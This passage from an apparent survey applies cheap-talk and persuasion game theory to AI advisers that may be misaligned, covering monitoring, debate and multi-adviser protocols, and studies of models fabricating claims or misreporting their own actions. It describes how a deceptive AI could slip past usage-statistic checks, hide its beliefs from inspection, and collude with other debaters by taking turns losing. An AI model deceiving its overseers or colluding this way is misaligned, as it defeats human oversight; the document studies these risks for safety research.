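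Lin and Liu contrast this with a school that wants all its students hired but gains more when an employer hires a good one. This school has no reason to swap good students for bad ones, so its preferred rule is fully credible.

An adviser with state-independent motives is on the border between these cases. Lin and Liu show that every rule is credible for such an adviser. The prosecutor, for example, doesn't care which defendants the judge convicts, so he gains nothing by swapping them. But even a slight preference for convicting the innocent would remove this credibility.

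This makes usage statistics a poor safeguard against some kinds of misalignment. If an AI reviews software changes and wants the flawed ones to go through, it can approve exactly as many changes as an honest reviewer would. Fudenberg and Liang make the same point about the misaligned AI in their medical example.

A listener who never learns the right answers can still constrain an adviser by tracking how often it gives each answer. *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* shows that if the same kind of question keeps coming up and the right answers are independent of each other, repeated advice without feedback gives results equivalent to those of a model like Lin and Liu's. But the listener has to know how often each answer should come up, which is plausible for questions about used cars but not for questions about ethics.

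### When lying has a cost

An adviser who is free to lie may still have reasons not to. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) mentions penalties after random audits, the effort of falsifying accounts, and a plain dislike of lying. He extends Crawford and Sobel's model by subtracting from the adviser's payoff an amount that grows with the size of the lie.

Suppose the AI wants 0.12 more than the right budget θ, and reporting the figure r costs it (r − θ)². If the listener can work out θ from each report, an AI that exaggerates slightly more gets a slightly larger budget but pays a larger cost. These effects balance when the report r(θ) satisfies

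(r(θ) − θ) · r′(θ) = 0.12

where r′(θ) is the rate at which the report rises with θ. An AI that sees 0 reports 0, and the exaggeration then grows towards 0.12. When the right budget is 0.50, the AI asks for about 0.62 and the listener sets the budget at 0.50. The AI pays for the lie and gets nothing for it, but if it told the truth, the listener would assume that it was exaggerating and cut the budget to less than 0.50.

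The AI can exaggerate only up to a point, because no report can exceed 1. When the right budget is above about 0.83, it always asks for 1, and the listener sets the budget at about 0.92. The listener's average loss is 0.0004, compared with 0.035 from cheap talk and 0.0144 from letting the AI decide. With a bias of 0.3, which would make cheap talk useless, the loss is still only about 0.005.

Reports approach the truth as the cost of lying becomes very large. When the cost is close to zero, the speaker exaggerates heavily and many different states lead to the same few reports. To interpret a report, the listener has to know both the bias and the cost, because the exaggeration depends on their ratio.

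### What could bind an AI

*Information Bargaining* (2025) divides commitment into three steps: the adviser chooses a rule, tells the listener what it is, and keeps to it. The listener must know the rule for commitment to make advice informative. If the prosecutor chose his investigation in secret, he would choose one that always found guilt. The judge would expect this and acquit everyone, just as with cheap talk.

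A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Once training stops, they fix how likely the model is to give each answer to each question, so in a sense it already follows a rule it can't break. But users can't read that rule from the weights, and the rule could be to work out which answer will persuade a particular user and give that answer.

Users can estimate the AI's rule by asking about policies whose results they know. This works badly against an AI that misleads them as much as they can tolerate. If the official can tolerate the AI calling up to half of bad policies good, and it does so exactly half the time, a test on 400 bad policies will typically be off by about 2.5 percentage points in either direction. The official couldn't tell whether the AI was within the limit, even if the AI didn't recognise the test.

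The weights are also only part of the rule, because a company that deploys the model can add its own instructions. Users could know those instructions if the company published them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants saw the exact instructions telling a chatbot to change their opinion. It finds that disclosing this intent made the chatbot less persuasive.

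Training a model to be honest might work like a cost of lying, or like a rule that binds with some probability. Either way, the listener needs to know how strong the effect is on the question at hand, which is hard to infer from tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found, in experiments on older Claude models, that training a model directly on cases like those in a test improved its score on that test but not on separate audits. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas carried over better. So a developer may make a model more honest, but a listener who sees only good test results can't be sure which kind of training produced them.

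Some developers publish specifications of how their models should behave. This is the closest thing to announcing a rule, and it gives outsiders something to check. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* breaks Anthropic's document into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's into 197. But a specification describes the behavior the developer is aiming for, and the model may not behave that way. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call OpenAI's document a "north star" that the company keeps refining its systems to match. *SpecEval* (2025) cites an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model more sycophantic, contrary to OpenAI's specification.

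A specification may not determine a model's answer even when the model tries to follow it. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) put models in situations where two desirable principles conflicted, and traced many of the disagreements among the models to contradictions and gaps in the specification.

Measuring how often models comply would help, and Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should report it. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* tested 16 models in scenarios involving conduct that their own makers' usage policies prohibit, and the models violated the policies in 2% to 79% of runs. But a low violation rate doesn't show that a rule binds with high probability in the sense of Lipnowski and colleagues' model, where the rule is equally likely to fail whatever the facts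 are. If an AI breaks its rule in 2% of cases, and these are exactly the cases in which it wants to mislead someone, the rule gives no protection when it is needed.

Anthropic has trained language models called Activation Oracles to answer questions about a model's internal activity, and has tested whether they can uncover misalignment introduced by further training. If such methods worked reliably, the listener wouldn't need to know the reporting rule, because inspecting the AI's internal activity could show whether it believed a particular answer.

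Inspection could be useful even if it missed many false claims. Suppose an AI calls every policy good, and inspection catches a fraction q of its false claims without ever flagging a true one. After an unflagged "good", the official's belief that the policy is good is 1/(2 − q), which reaches the required 2/3 when q is one half. At q = 0.9, following the unflagged advice is worth 0.4 per policy, compared with 0.5 if the AI were completely honest. However, the official has to know q, and q would fall if the AI learned to hide what it believed.

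An AI can also show evidence that people can check directly. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) proves that an adviser who gathers such evidence privately, and can hide it but not forge it, can often do as well as one with full commitment. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026), the adviser publicly commits to one experiment, then secretly runs others and shows only some of the results. The adviser can't do as well as with full commitment if the listener is unsure enough about how many extra experiments the adviser can run, and the adviser would gain from picking among them. An AI can easily repeat an analysis many times and choose which results to show, and its users rarely know how often it has repeated the analysis.

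### Whether the developer is the real adviser

The main objection to using persuasion models for current AI systems is that an AI answers after seeing the facts and can't commit beforehand to how it will answer. Its promises don't change this. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies agents that make promises they have no way to keep, for instance because they can't act after the conversation ends or remember it later.

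A defender of these models can reply that the developer is the real adviser. The developer trains the model and writes its specification before any user asks a question, much as the prosecutor chooses an investigation before anyone knows what it will find. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as defining how the company wants its models to behave across the whole range of users' queries. A developer can also sign contracts, and *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) shows that enforceable payments can substitute for a binding rule, because an adviser has no reason to mislead if it would forfeit enough money whenever the listener's action didn't fit the facts. A developer could offer a warranty of this kind, at least for advice whose results eventually become known.

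This reply is convincing when the worry is about the developer's own interests. A company that earns money from each sale its shopping assistant makes can choose in advance how much the assistant exaggerates, and the prosecutor example suggests that the company might leave customers no better off than with no advice. Buyers may be able to demand more informative advice. A hospital that refused to use any diagnostic AI without proof that the AI reported its findings accurately would be acting like the judge who commits to acquitting whenever any doubt remains.

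The commitment assumption works less well when the AI may have aims its developer didn't intend. The developer didn't choose the rule such an AI follows and may not know what it is, so the developer can't announce it. Yachbes and Tardos assume that the AI itself commits to a rule that serves its own misaligned aims, but nobody has shown how an AI could do that in a way users could verify. Cheap talk seems the better model for such an AI, unless inspection or a cost of lying gives users another reason to believe what it says.

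The timing of the developer's commitment can also be a problem. A developer training a model to answer medical questions doesn't know which patients will be sick. But if users ask whether the company's own products are safe, the developer may have known the answer before it chose how the model would respond. It is then like a prosecutor who chooses the investigation after learning that the defendant is innocent.

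## The case for consulting several advisers

Even if nobody can bind an AI to a rule, the listener can ask a second AI and compare the answers. How much this helps depends on the advisers' preferences and on whether each knows what the other has said.

### Two advisers on one budget

Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, study a listener who consults two biased experts in turn. They prove that consulting both never helps if the experts are biased in the same direction, and always helps if they are biased in opposite directions.

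Suppose two AIs both want too large a budget, and the listener plans to use the lower of their two figures. The first AI to speak exaggerates slightly. The second also wants more money, so it repeats that figure. The listener would have learned as much from the less biased AI alone.

Suppose a generous AI wants a budget 0.12 above the right one, θ, and a frugal AI wants a budget 0.12 below it. The generous AI recommends a figure first. If the frugal AI then recommends a figure at least 0.24 lower, the listener adopts the frugal AI's figure. Otherwise, the listener adopts the generous AI's.

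Suppose θ is 0.60 and the generous AI reports it truthfully. The frugal AI wants 0.48 but could only replace 0.60 with 0.36 or less, which is no closer to 0.48, so it does not object. If the generous AI reports 0.70 instead, the frugal AI can answer 0.46, which is close to what it wants. The generous AI then gets 0.46 instead of 0.60, so it does better to tell the truth. The listener is free to believe the objection because objections never occur in equilibrium.

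This threat fails when θ is below 0.24, because a budget 0.24 below θ would be negative. The generous AI then says only "below 0.24", and the listener sets the budget at 0.12. The listener's average loss is about 0.001, compared with 0.035 from either AI alone. Krishna and Morgan prove that a single exchange of this kind can never reveal everything, but a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal can.

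The result for advisers with the same bias depends on the second adviser hearing the first one's report. *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008) shows that if the two report separately, a truthful equilibrium exists however large their biases are. The listener again uses the lower figure. If one AI reports θ, the other can't raise the budget by exaggerating and would be worse off if it lowered the budget.

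Relying on this equilibrium would be unwise. Neither AI loses anything by asking for 0.12 too much, and if both do, a listener who trusts the lower figure gives them exactly the budget they want.

### Asking each adviser where it has no reason to lie

When the listener has more than one quantity to decide, they can use each adviser's honesty on one question to keep the other adviser honest. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) proves that two advisers can then almost always reveal everything they know, however large their conflict with the listener.

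Suppose a city has to decide how many millions to spend on roads and on parks. The right figures are 40 and 30, which two AIs know and the city doesn't. One AI wants to spend 10 too much on each. The other wants to move 10 from parks to roads. The AI that wants more of everything has no quarrel with the city about the *difference* between the two figures, and the AI that favours roads has no quarrel about the *total*. So the city asks each AI only about the quantity on which they agree:

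- The AI that wants more of everything says that roads should get 10 more than parks.
- The AI that favours roads says that the total should be 70.
- The only figures that fit both answers are 40 and 30.

If the AI that wants more of everything claimed a difference of 14, the city would spend 42 and 28. That AI wants 50 and 40. The true figures, 40 and 30, are √200, or about 14.1, away from that point, and the false ones are √208, or about 14.4, away, so the lie leaves the AI slightly worse off. The distances are the same if the other AI, which wants 50 and 20, raises the total to 74. In each case, one AI's honest answer confines the outcome to a line, and the truth is the point on that line closest to what the other AI wants. The biases are at right angles here, but they only need to lie along different lines.

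The city has to know the direction of each AI's bias. Suppose the AI it asks about the difference secretly favours roads too. That AI would report 30 instead of 10, and the city would spend 50 on roads and 20 on parks, the split the AI prefers. An unknown direction of bias is therefore more harmful here than a large bias in a known direction.

*Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk* (Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger, 2019) studies a listener who knows only a range of possible directions for each adviser's bias and doesn't know its size. It proves that if the advisers can reveal everything in some equilibrium, they can also do so in one where a small lie brings only a small punishment.

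Limits on what the listener can do cause a different problem. Ambrus and Takahashi describe a policymaker who divides a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants more for education and a right-wing analyst wants more for the military. Battaglini's method would take the education figure from the right-wing analyst and the military figure from the left-wing one. But if the left-wing analyst truthfully says the military needs 60% of the budget, the right-wing analyst can say education needs 50%. The policymaker can't spend 110%, so must choose another budget without knowing who lied.

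If the advisers' biases are large and point in sufficiently different directions, any choice the policymaker makes after conflicting reports would reward one of them for lying, so no equilibrium reveals the state exactly. Exact revelation remains possible when the sizes of the two biases add up to no more than half the greatest distance between possible states, but it may require the policymaker to change the decision sharply in response to tiny disagreements. Ambrus and Takahashi show that if the policymaker's beliefs cannot jump when two reports differ slightly, exact revelation is often impossible however small the biases are. Even with large biases, though, the advisers can usually convey some information.

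People also find it hard to combine the answers. In an experiment in *Communication with multiple senders* (Vespa and Wilson, 2016), two advisers knew which of 129,600 points was correct. When each adviser was unbiased on one of the two issues, just under a quarter of the listeners' choices were exactly right and many others were close. When both advisers were biased on both issues, as in the roads and parks example, listeners ignored what an answer about one issue implied for the other. This suggests asking questions in a form that matches the advisers' biases, which again requires knowing those biases.

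### Competition between misaligned AIs

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether a market of AI systems could serve a user well even if none of them is aligned. In their game, each provider commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how its model replies at every point. The user sees these rules, talks to the models and then acts. Each provider's payoff depends on what the user does, and payoffs run from 0 to 1.

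Their main condition is that some weighted average of the providers' aims comes close to the user's. Let u(a, y) be the user's payoff from action a in state y, and Uᵢ(a, y) the payoff of provider i. There must be weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that for every action and state

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults several medical AIs, each sponsored by a drug company. Each AI's objective combines patients' recovery with sales of its sponsor's drug. If every relevant company has an AI in the market, the commercial interests cancel out, so the average of the AIs' objectives matches the doctor's own.

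They prove that if one perfectly aligned AI could lead the user to the best action, then the user's payoff in every equilibrium is within 2ε of what that AI would have provided. A courtroom example from their paper illustrates the proof. A defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and the judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gets the same payoff as the judge for a conviction and nothing for an acquittal. The defence gets the same payoff as the judge for an acquittal and nothing for a conviction. The two lawyers' payoffs therefore always add up to the judge's.

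Suppose each lawyer ignores the other and chooses the reporting rule that would work best if they were the only adviser. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge already leans towards conviction. The defence calls every innocent defendant innocent, along with half the guilty ones. The judge, who acquits when undecided between the two verdicts, averages 5/3, the same as with no advice.

| | Prosecutor | Defence | Judge |
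|---|---|---|---|
| Each lawyer ignores the other | 2/3 | 1 | 5/3 |
| Everything comes out | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |

This isn't an equilibrium once the lawyers take account of each other, because the prosecutor can double his payoff by revealing everything. More generally, whenever the judge gets less than 2, the lawyers together get less than 2, so at least one of them would gain by revealing everything. The benefit comes from competition, since combining the reports of two advisers who ignore each other produced none.

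Collina and colleagues also study a user who tries all the models and then uses only the best one. The same 2ε guarantee holds, now without assuming that an aligned AI could lead the user to the best possible action. Any provider that would prefer the honest outcome can get the user to choose its model by offering an honest one.

Another result, much weaker in practice, covers a user who honestly reports her current beliefs in each round and doesn't always choose the best action. With two possible actions, the theorem needs about 600 trillion rounds of conversation to guarantee, with 99% probability, that her estimates are within 0.1 of the right ones.

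The condition might hold simply because alignment is hard. If developers aim at the user's goals and miss in independent random directions, the errors average out. The paper's formula implies that with ten actions and ten states, 415 such AIs would be enough to reduce ε to 0.1 with 95% probability.

Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted combination of real models' aims can approximate a user's. In one test, a language model's ratings of 1,000 ethical scenarios stood in for the user's. They then reworded the model's instructions in 100 ways to produce 100 imperfectly aligned AIs. The best weighted combination of these had a squared error about 52% below that of the best single AI. With film ratings, where the target was the average rating by real viewers, the reduction was about 75%. A simple average did worse than the best single AI on films, so the improvement there depended on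 choosing the weights. In survey data on political and social questions, combinations of nine language models also came closer to individual people's answers than any one model did.

In the equilibria computed for small simulated markets of up to six AIs, the user never did worse than the theorem predicts and often did better. In most cases, much of the gain came from adding a second AI.

These experiments support the claim that a mixture of models can resemble a user better than any single model, but they don't show that real providers compete as the theorem requires. The theorem assumes commitment, and Collina and colleagues acknowledge that cheap talk may become the more relevant model as AI agents keep more memory and change over time.

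The condition also fails when all providers share an interest. Suppose two drug companies each gain 0.2 when the doctor prescribes their own drug. If every patient needs one of the two drugs, the average of the companies' aims contains an extra 0.1 whichever drug the doctor prescribes, and the constant c removes it. If some patients need no drug, the extra 0.1 appears only when the doctor prescribes something. The best constant then leaves an ε of 0.05, and neither company has a commercial reason to say that a patient needs no drug.

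### Debate before a judge who can check one step

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *AI debate* in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a human judge rewards the winner. Collina and colleagues point out that debaters want to win, whereas the providers in their own model want to influence what the user does.

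*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a large software change. One AI writes the code and another reviews it for flaws. The reviewer says that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input, and the coder responds by tracing the function step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, which calls a library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. The judge can now settle the dispute by checking the version number, without having read the rest of the code.

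Debate differs from cheap talk because it ends in a claim the judge can check. The AIs make their earlier statements without penalty or verification, but each statement commits its speaker to a narrower claim. If each claim rests on ten smaller ones, six rounds are enough to get from a claim that depends on a million basic steps to one of those steps.

This advantage disappears if the judge can't assess any step. A dishonest debater can argue for "no" as fluently as an honest one argues for "yes". A judge who can't tell a good argument from a bad one keeps the belief she started with, like a novice hearing two chess experts recommend different moves. Debate therefore seems promising for software and much less so for the moral status of insects, unless that question breaks down into parts that people can judge reliably.

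Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that a judge with limited computing ability can decide very hard problems by judging a debate between two AIs, but their proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. With real debaters, a dishonest AI can split an easy question into subclaims so difficult that its opponent can't find the false one, even when both know one exists. Barnes (2020) reported this *obfuscated arguments problem* in debate experiments. A later protocol avoided it by making the debaters write out the whole argument in a form people could check, but debate then saved much less effort.

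In the newer protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one AI, the *prover*, breaks its claim into subclaims. The other, the *estimator*, only has to estimate the probability of each subclaim. The prover must then pick one of those probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If the estimator suspects a hidden flaw but can't find it, it can assign low probabilities to many subclaims. The estimator wins if the prover can't show that any particular probability is wrong.

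Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, using not much more computing power than its opponent. An honest prover can also win, but only with an argument whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. Suppose a claim needs 100 independent subclaims all to be true. If the estimator lowers each probability from 1 to 0.99, the probability of the whole claim falls to 0.37. An argument that needs only 80 of 100 tests to succeed would hardly be affected. The protocol therefore rejects some correct arguments to be safe against false ones. An earlier version of the paper defined this stability condition wrongly, which caused an error in its main theorem that the July 2026 revision corrects.

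The proof also assumes that the debaters' rewards are exactly opposed. This describes the training reasonably well, but a misaligned AI may care about things other than its reward.

### When the advisers fail together

Two advisers' agreement is strong evidence only if they would not both be misaligned at once. Take the official who hears from an AI that either is honest or calls every policy good, with α at 0.8. Suppose the official asks two such AIs and adopts a policy only if both call it good. Both will say "good" about a bad policy only if both are misaligned. If ρ is the correlation between their types, this has probability

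(1 − α)² + ρα(1 − α) = 0.04 + 0.16ρ

A good policy always gets two "goods", so when they agree, the official's belief that the policy is good is 1/(1.04 + 0.16ρ).

| Correlation ρ | Chance that both are misaligned | Belief after both say "good" | Official's average payoff per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0.96 | 0.46 |
| 0.25 | 8% | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| 0.75 | 16% | 0.86 | 0.34 |
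| 1 | 20% | 0.83 | 0.30 |

With independent AIs, the second opinion raises the official's payoff from 0.30 to 0.46, close to the 0.50 that complete honesty would give. The gain is half as large when the correlation between the AIs is 0.5, and it disappears when the correlation is 1.

Adding more advisers doesn't solve this problem. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a common cause, such as shared training data, gives all the AIs the same type, and that otherwise their types are independent. Then there is at least a 10% chance that they are all misaligned, however many there are. Even if a thousand of these AIs called a policy good, the official's belief that it is good could not rise above 1/1.1, or about 0.91, which is lower than it would be if two independent AIs called it good.

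Correlation between the AIs' errors also weakens the averaging argument for competition. If 415 AIs miss the user's goals in random directions, their errors cancel. If they all learned from similar data and from raters with similar blind spots, the average keeps the errors they share. Using models from different developers probably helps, but those models may still share faults because developers often use similar methods and sometimes train on each other's outputs. AISI's list of open problems includes how to define "independence" between models for safety methods that rely on it.

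Advisers could collude even when the rules set them against each other. Suppose a debater gets 1 for winning and −1 for losing, and both debaters would gain G if the judge accepted a certain false answer. A debater who could win by exposing the error gives up 2 by staying quiet, so in a single debate it will stay quiet only if G is above 2. Over a long series of debates, though, the two could take turns losing. Each would then win as often as before, so even a small G could make collusion worthwhile.

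The debaters might be able to take turns winning without communicating. AISI warns that AIs may coordinate in ways people wouldn't expect, which would make collusion harder to detect. Erasing the debaters' memories between debates would stop them from tracking whose turn it was, but copies of one model could still follow a common rule, such as letting the first speaker win.

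## Whether AI advisers and human listeners behave as the models assume

The theory assumes that an adviser sends whatever message best serves its aims, and that the listener uses Bayes' rule to work out how informative the message is. Experiments with language models as advisers and people as listeners suggest that neither assumption describes behavior well.

### Language models in the budget game

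Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave the standard budget game to eight language models. They told each model the state (a number from 0 to 1), both sides' payoffs and the model's bias b, and asked it for one short message to the listener. They set b to 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12. Some prompts only stated the rules, some told the model to maximise its own payoff, and some stressed honesty. They collected 39,569 messages, including those from follow-up tests.

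They measured how far the messages narrowed down the state, on a scale from 0% for babbling to 100% for full revelation. These averages leave out one model, Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format too often:

| Bias b | Most informative equilibrium | The models' messages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 53% | 96% | 1.8 |
| 0.04 | 33% | 91% | 2.8 |
| 0.08 | 22% | 85% | 3.9 |
| 0.12 | 18% | 82% | 4.5 |

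The models gave less information as their bias grew, as the theory predicts, but always far more than any equilibrium allows. They mostly reported the state plus their bias, rather than dividing the states into intervals. For example, a model with a bias of 0.12 would report a state of 0.30 as 0.42. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of the state plus the bias. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff, instead of stressing honesty, made almost no difference.

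In theory this can't last, because once the listener subtracts 0.12, the AI does better by adding 0.24. The models didn't make that adjustment, but they had little incentive to, because each message was a one-off and they received no feedback on how the listener used it.

The listener does much better with these models than with a strategic adviser. At a bias of 0.12, a listener who subtracts the bias loses almost nothing. Even a listener who believes every figure loses at most 0.0144 on average, compared with 0.035 in the two-interval equilibrium.

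### Whether the models could have been vaguer

Hasani Balyani and colleagues then told the models how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has, but not where the boundaries are. The four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, could often find the boundaries. Depending on the bias, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so in between 20% and 64%. The other four models almost never did.

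The formula for the boundaries is standard, so these models may have reproduced it from their training data. To test whether they were calculating or just following instructions, the study also gave them a number of intervals too large for any equilibrium. Gemini 3.5 Flash named a true equilibrium interval anyway in 9% to 35% of its messages, while the other models did so in at most 2%. GPT-5.5 mostly replied with labels such as "Interval 9", which fit the false instruction. Gemini is the only model for which there is good evidence that it detected the error.

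None of the models used the equilibrium intervals without the hint. This wasn't because they misunderstood the game. When asked what action each side wanted, the reasoning models got both answers right 91% of the time.

The models' honesty doesn't establish that they prefer honesty, because vagueness would have increased their losses. The study's listener was a statistical program that used the collected messages to estimate what each message meant. Against that listener, a model with a bias of 0.12 has an average loss of 0.0144 if its messages reveal the state and 0.0496 if they reveal only which of the two equilibrium intervals contains it. The hint about the number of intervals made the models worse off in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore say that their results don't show what these models would do if vagueness reduced their losses. A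 sharper test might be to tell a model that the listener will subtract 0.12 and check whether the model adds 0.24.

The bias also came only from a payoff stated in the prompt. A model that treats such a payoff as part of a puzzle might behave differently if training had given it an aim of its own.

A measurement error nearly hid the difference between the reasoning models and the others. The original program took the first number in each message and put all the numbers on one scale. This worked for messages such as "0.42", but once the models began to name intervals, the program read "Interval 7" as 7 and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" as 0.51. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 gave the exact boundaries in 80% of its messages, but the program classed it as using only two intervals. Another fault prevented the program from ever counting more than two. Hasani Balyani and colleagues corrected both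 faults and then checked the wording of every message directly, without relying on a statistical estimate.

### Advisers that learn from results

Advisers that learn how the listener responds behave more as the theory predicts. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) simulated an adviser and a listener that both start with arbitrary estimates of what each choice is worth and gradually settle on the choices that have worked best. They used six possible states and ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias.

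Most pairs ended up very close to an equilibrium. When the bias was too large for complete honesty but small enough to allow some communication, they reached either the most informative equilibrium or the next most informative. They did less well with smaller biases. The states were 0.2 apart, so an adviser with a bias below 0.1 had no reason to lie, but the simulated advisers revealed everything only when their bias was close to zero. In one variant, where low states were more likely than high ones, the listener sometimes did worse than it would have by ignoring the adviser. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation for this.

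*The Algorithmic Advantage* studies a learning adviser whose listener always knows what its messages currently mean. In simulations, an adviser with an upward bias sends one message for all states above a threshold and reveals lower states almost exactly. It keeps trying to exaggerate by using the message for the next state up, and the listener keeps adjusting its interpretation. Both sides do better on average than in the best equilibrium of Crawford and Sobel's model.

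The paper extends its results to listeners who have to learn, as long as they learn faster than the adviser does. If a developer updated a model faster than its users could work out what its answers now meant, the model's exaggeration would start to mislead them.

Researchers have also trained language models directly to persuade. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used records of more than a thousand criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London. A small language model played the prosecutor and had to argue from a fixed list of evidence. A larger one played a juror and gave its probability of convicting after each of three rounds. The prosecutor's reward depended almost entirely on how much this probability rose.

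With a juror that started at 0.1, training increased the average rise from 0.49 to 0.86 for one model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for another. The prosecutor went from making up about one claim per trial to making up more than six. The trained models also made up more claims in two settings outside their training, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

The prosecutor in "Bayesian Persuasion" had to report whatever the investigation found, and so could never be this persuasive. If a starting belief of 0.1 is accurate, a Bayesian juror's beliefs must still average 0.1 after hearing the prosecutor, whereas this juror's beliefs averaged about 0.96. The comparison is rough because the juror model was only instructed to start at 0.1, but it clearly didn't allow for the prosecutor's motives. It also never learned from being misled, because the training changed only the prosecutor. A model trained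 this way learns what works on a listener that doesn't adapt, which in these trials included fabrication, misrepresentation and pressure on the juror to change its mind. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in belief, but the reward didn't depend on whether a method was honest.

Some of the fabrications may not have been lies in the ordinary sense. Wei and colleagues asked the models whether claims they had invented were true. As training went on, the inventions became more obvious, but the models became worse at recognising them, especially when asked in the middle of a trial. In the theory, the adviser knows the state and chooses what to say about it. An adviser that has come to accept its own inventions would be harder to catch by inspecting its beliefs.

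Penalties for fabrication and similar tactics helped, particularly when Wei and colleagues combined them with guidance on acceptable methods and a few examples of honest argument. Training the models to detect fabrications did not reliably make them more honest.

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, earlier used similar training to make a small model about as persuasive as much larger ones, and its advantage carried over to listener models it hadn't trained against. They based their measurements on Bayesian persuasion, but their adviser sees the state before it writes and hasn't committed to a rule for what it will say. The set-up is closer to cheap talk with a listener that never becomes suspicious.

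### Models that misreport what they have done

Models sometimes mislead without training or instructions to do so. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, tested eight models, all of them now old. The model chose one of two actions, sent the other player a message in its own words, and the other player then chose. Taylor and Bergen counted a misreport whenever the message named one action and the model had chosen the other. With 144 trials per model, each row of this table covers 1,152 trials:

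| Situation | Misreports |
|---|---|
| The players' interests are opposed | 217 (19%) |
| The same, with a reminder that lying is wrong | 108 (9%) |
| The same, but the other player has already chosen | 50 (4%) |
| Both players do best by coordinating | 172 (15%) |
| Nothing is at stake | 64 (6%) |

The models misreported much less when the message came too late to affect the other player, as we would expect if some of the misreports were strategic. But they misreported nearly as often when honesty would have helped them as when the players' interests were opposed, so many of the misreports were probably mistakes. In a game of opposed interests, a fully strategic player would make false claims about half the time, and its messages would be worthless. Llama 3 70B, which misreported most, only just reached that level. GPT-3.5 Turbo never misreported in that game.

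### How people treat biased advice

People in laboratory experiments also tell the truth more than the theory predicts. In Cai and Wang's (2006) *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, people played a version of Crawford and Sobel's game. Advisers gave less information as their bias grew, but still more than the most informative equilibrium allows, and listeners relied on it more than they would in that equilibrium. Condorelli and Furlan cite the same experiment as evidence of slightly too little communication, which contradicts the paper's title.

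Listeners who trust advisers more than the theory recommends are being reasonable if those advisers are more honest than it predicts. It is harder to say whether people adjust their trust correctly when an adviser's motives change.

Chung and Harbaugh tested this with 80 students, half of them advisers and half clients. One of two projects, A or B, was worth $10 to the client and the other nothing, and only the adviser knew which. The client also had an alternative worth anything from $0 to $10. Advisers earned money only if the client chose A or B. These are the results from the last five rounds of each version, once people had some practice:

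| Version | False claims for A | False claims for B | A accepted | B accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both projects pay the adviser the same | 11% | 10% | 81% | 76% |
| A pays the adviser twice as much | 41% | 13% | 45% | 77% |
| A may or may not pay more, with equal probability | 33% | 35% | 52% | 72% |
| Both pay the same, but B is worth at most $5 to the client | 62% | 3% | 58% | 45% |

When A paid the adviser twice as much as B, an adviser who didn't mind lying would have recommended A every time, and the recommendation would have given the client no information. The real advisers recommended A less than half the time when B was the better project. A recommendation of A was therefore right 68% of the time, and clients should have accepted it about that often. They accepted it only 45% of the time, as if the advisers didn't mind lying.

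In the third version, the client knew only that the adviser had an even chance of earning more from A. Advisers who earned the same from both projects recommended B in 51% of the cases where A was better, because a recommendation of A looked suspicious. Morris predicts this behaviour from a good adviser who doesn't want to look biased. The advisers took several rounds to discover it. The clients never seemed to notice, and accepted recommendations of B 72% of the time, although 66% would have been best. They were also too suspicious of recommendations of A, which matched the bias they knew about.

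Advisers named the better project about 90% of the time when both projects paid them the same. This fell to about 73% when the client knew that project A paid the adviser more, and to about 66% when the client didn't know. That favours disclosure, but Chung and Harbaugh cite an earlier experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) in which listeners didn't discount enough for a bias they knew about, and advisers exaggerated more once they had disclosed it.

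Even so, the advice helped clients. Given how the advisers behaved, clients would have earned about $20 over the four versions by ignoring them. They actually earned $27.42, and could have earned $30.06 by responding to the advice as well as possible. With completely honest advisers, they could have earned $37.50.

This value depended on how willing the advisers were to lie, which varied a lot. When lying was profitable, 8 of the 40 advisers lied less than 20% of the time and 7 lied at least 80% of the time, and those who lied more earned more.

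### A chess player with two lying advisers

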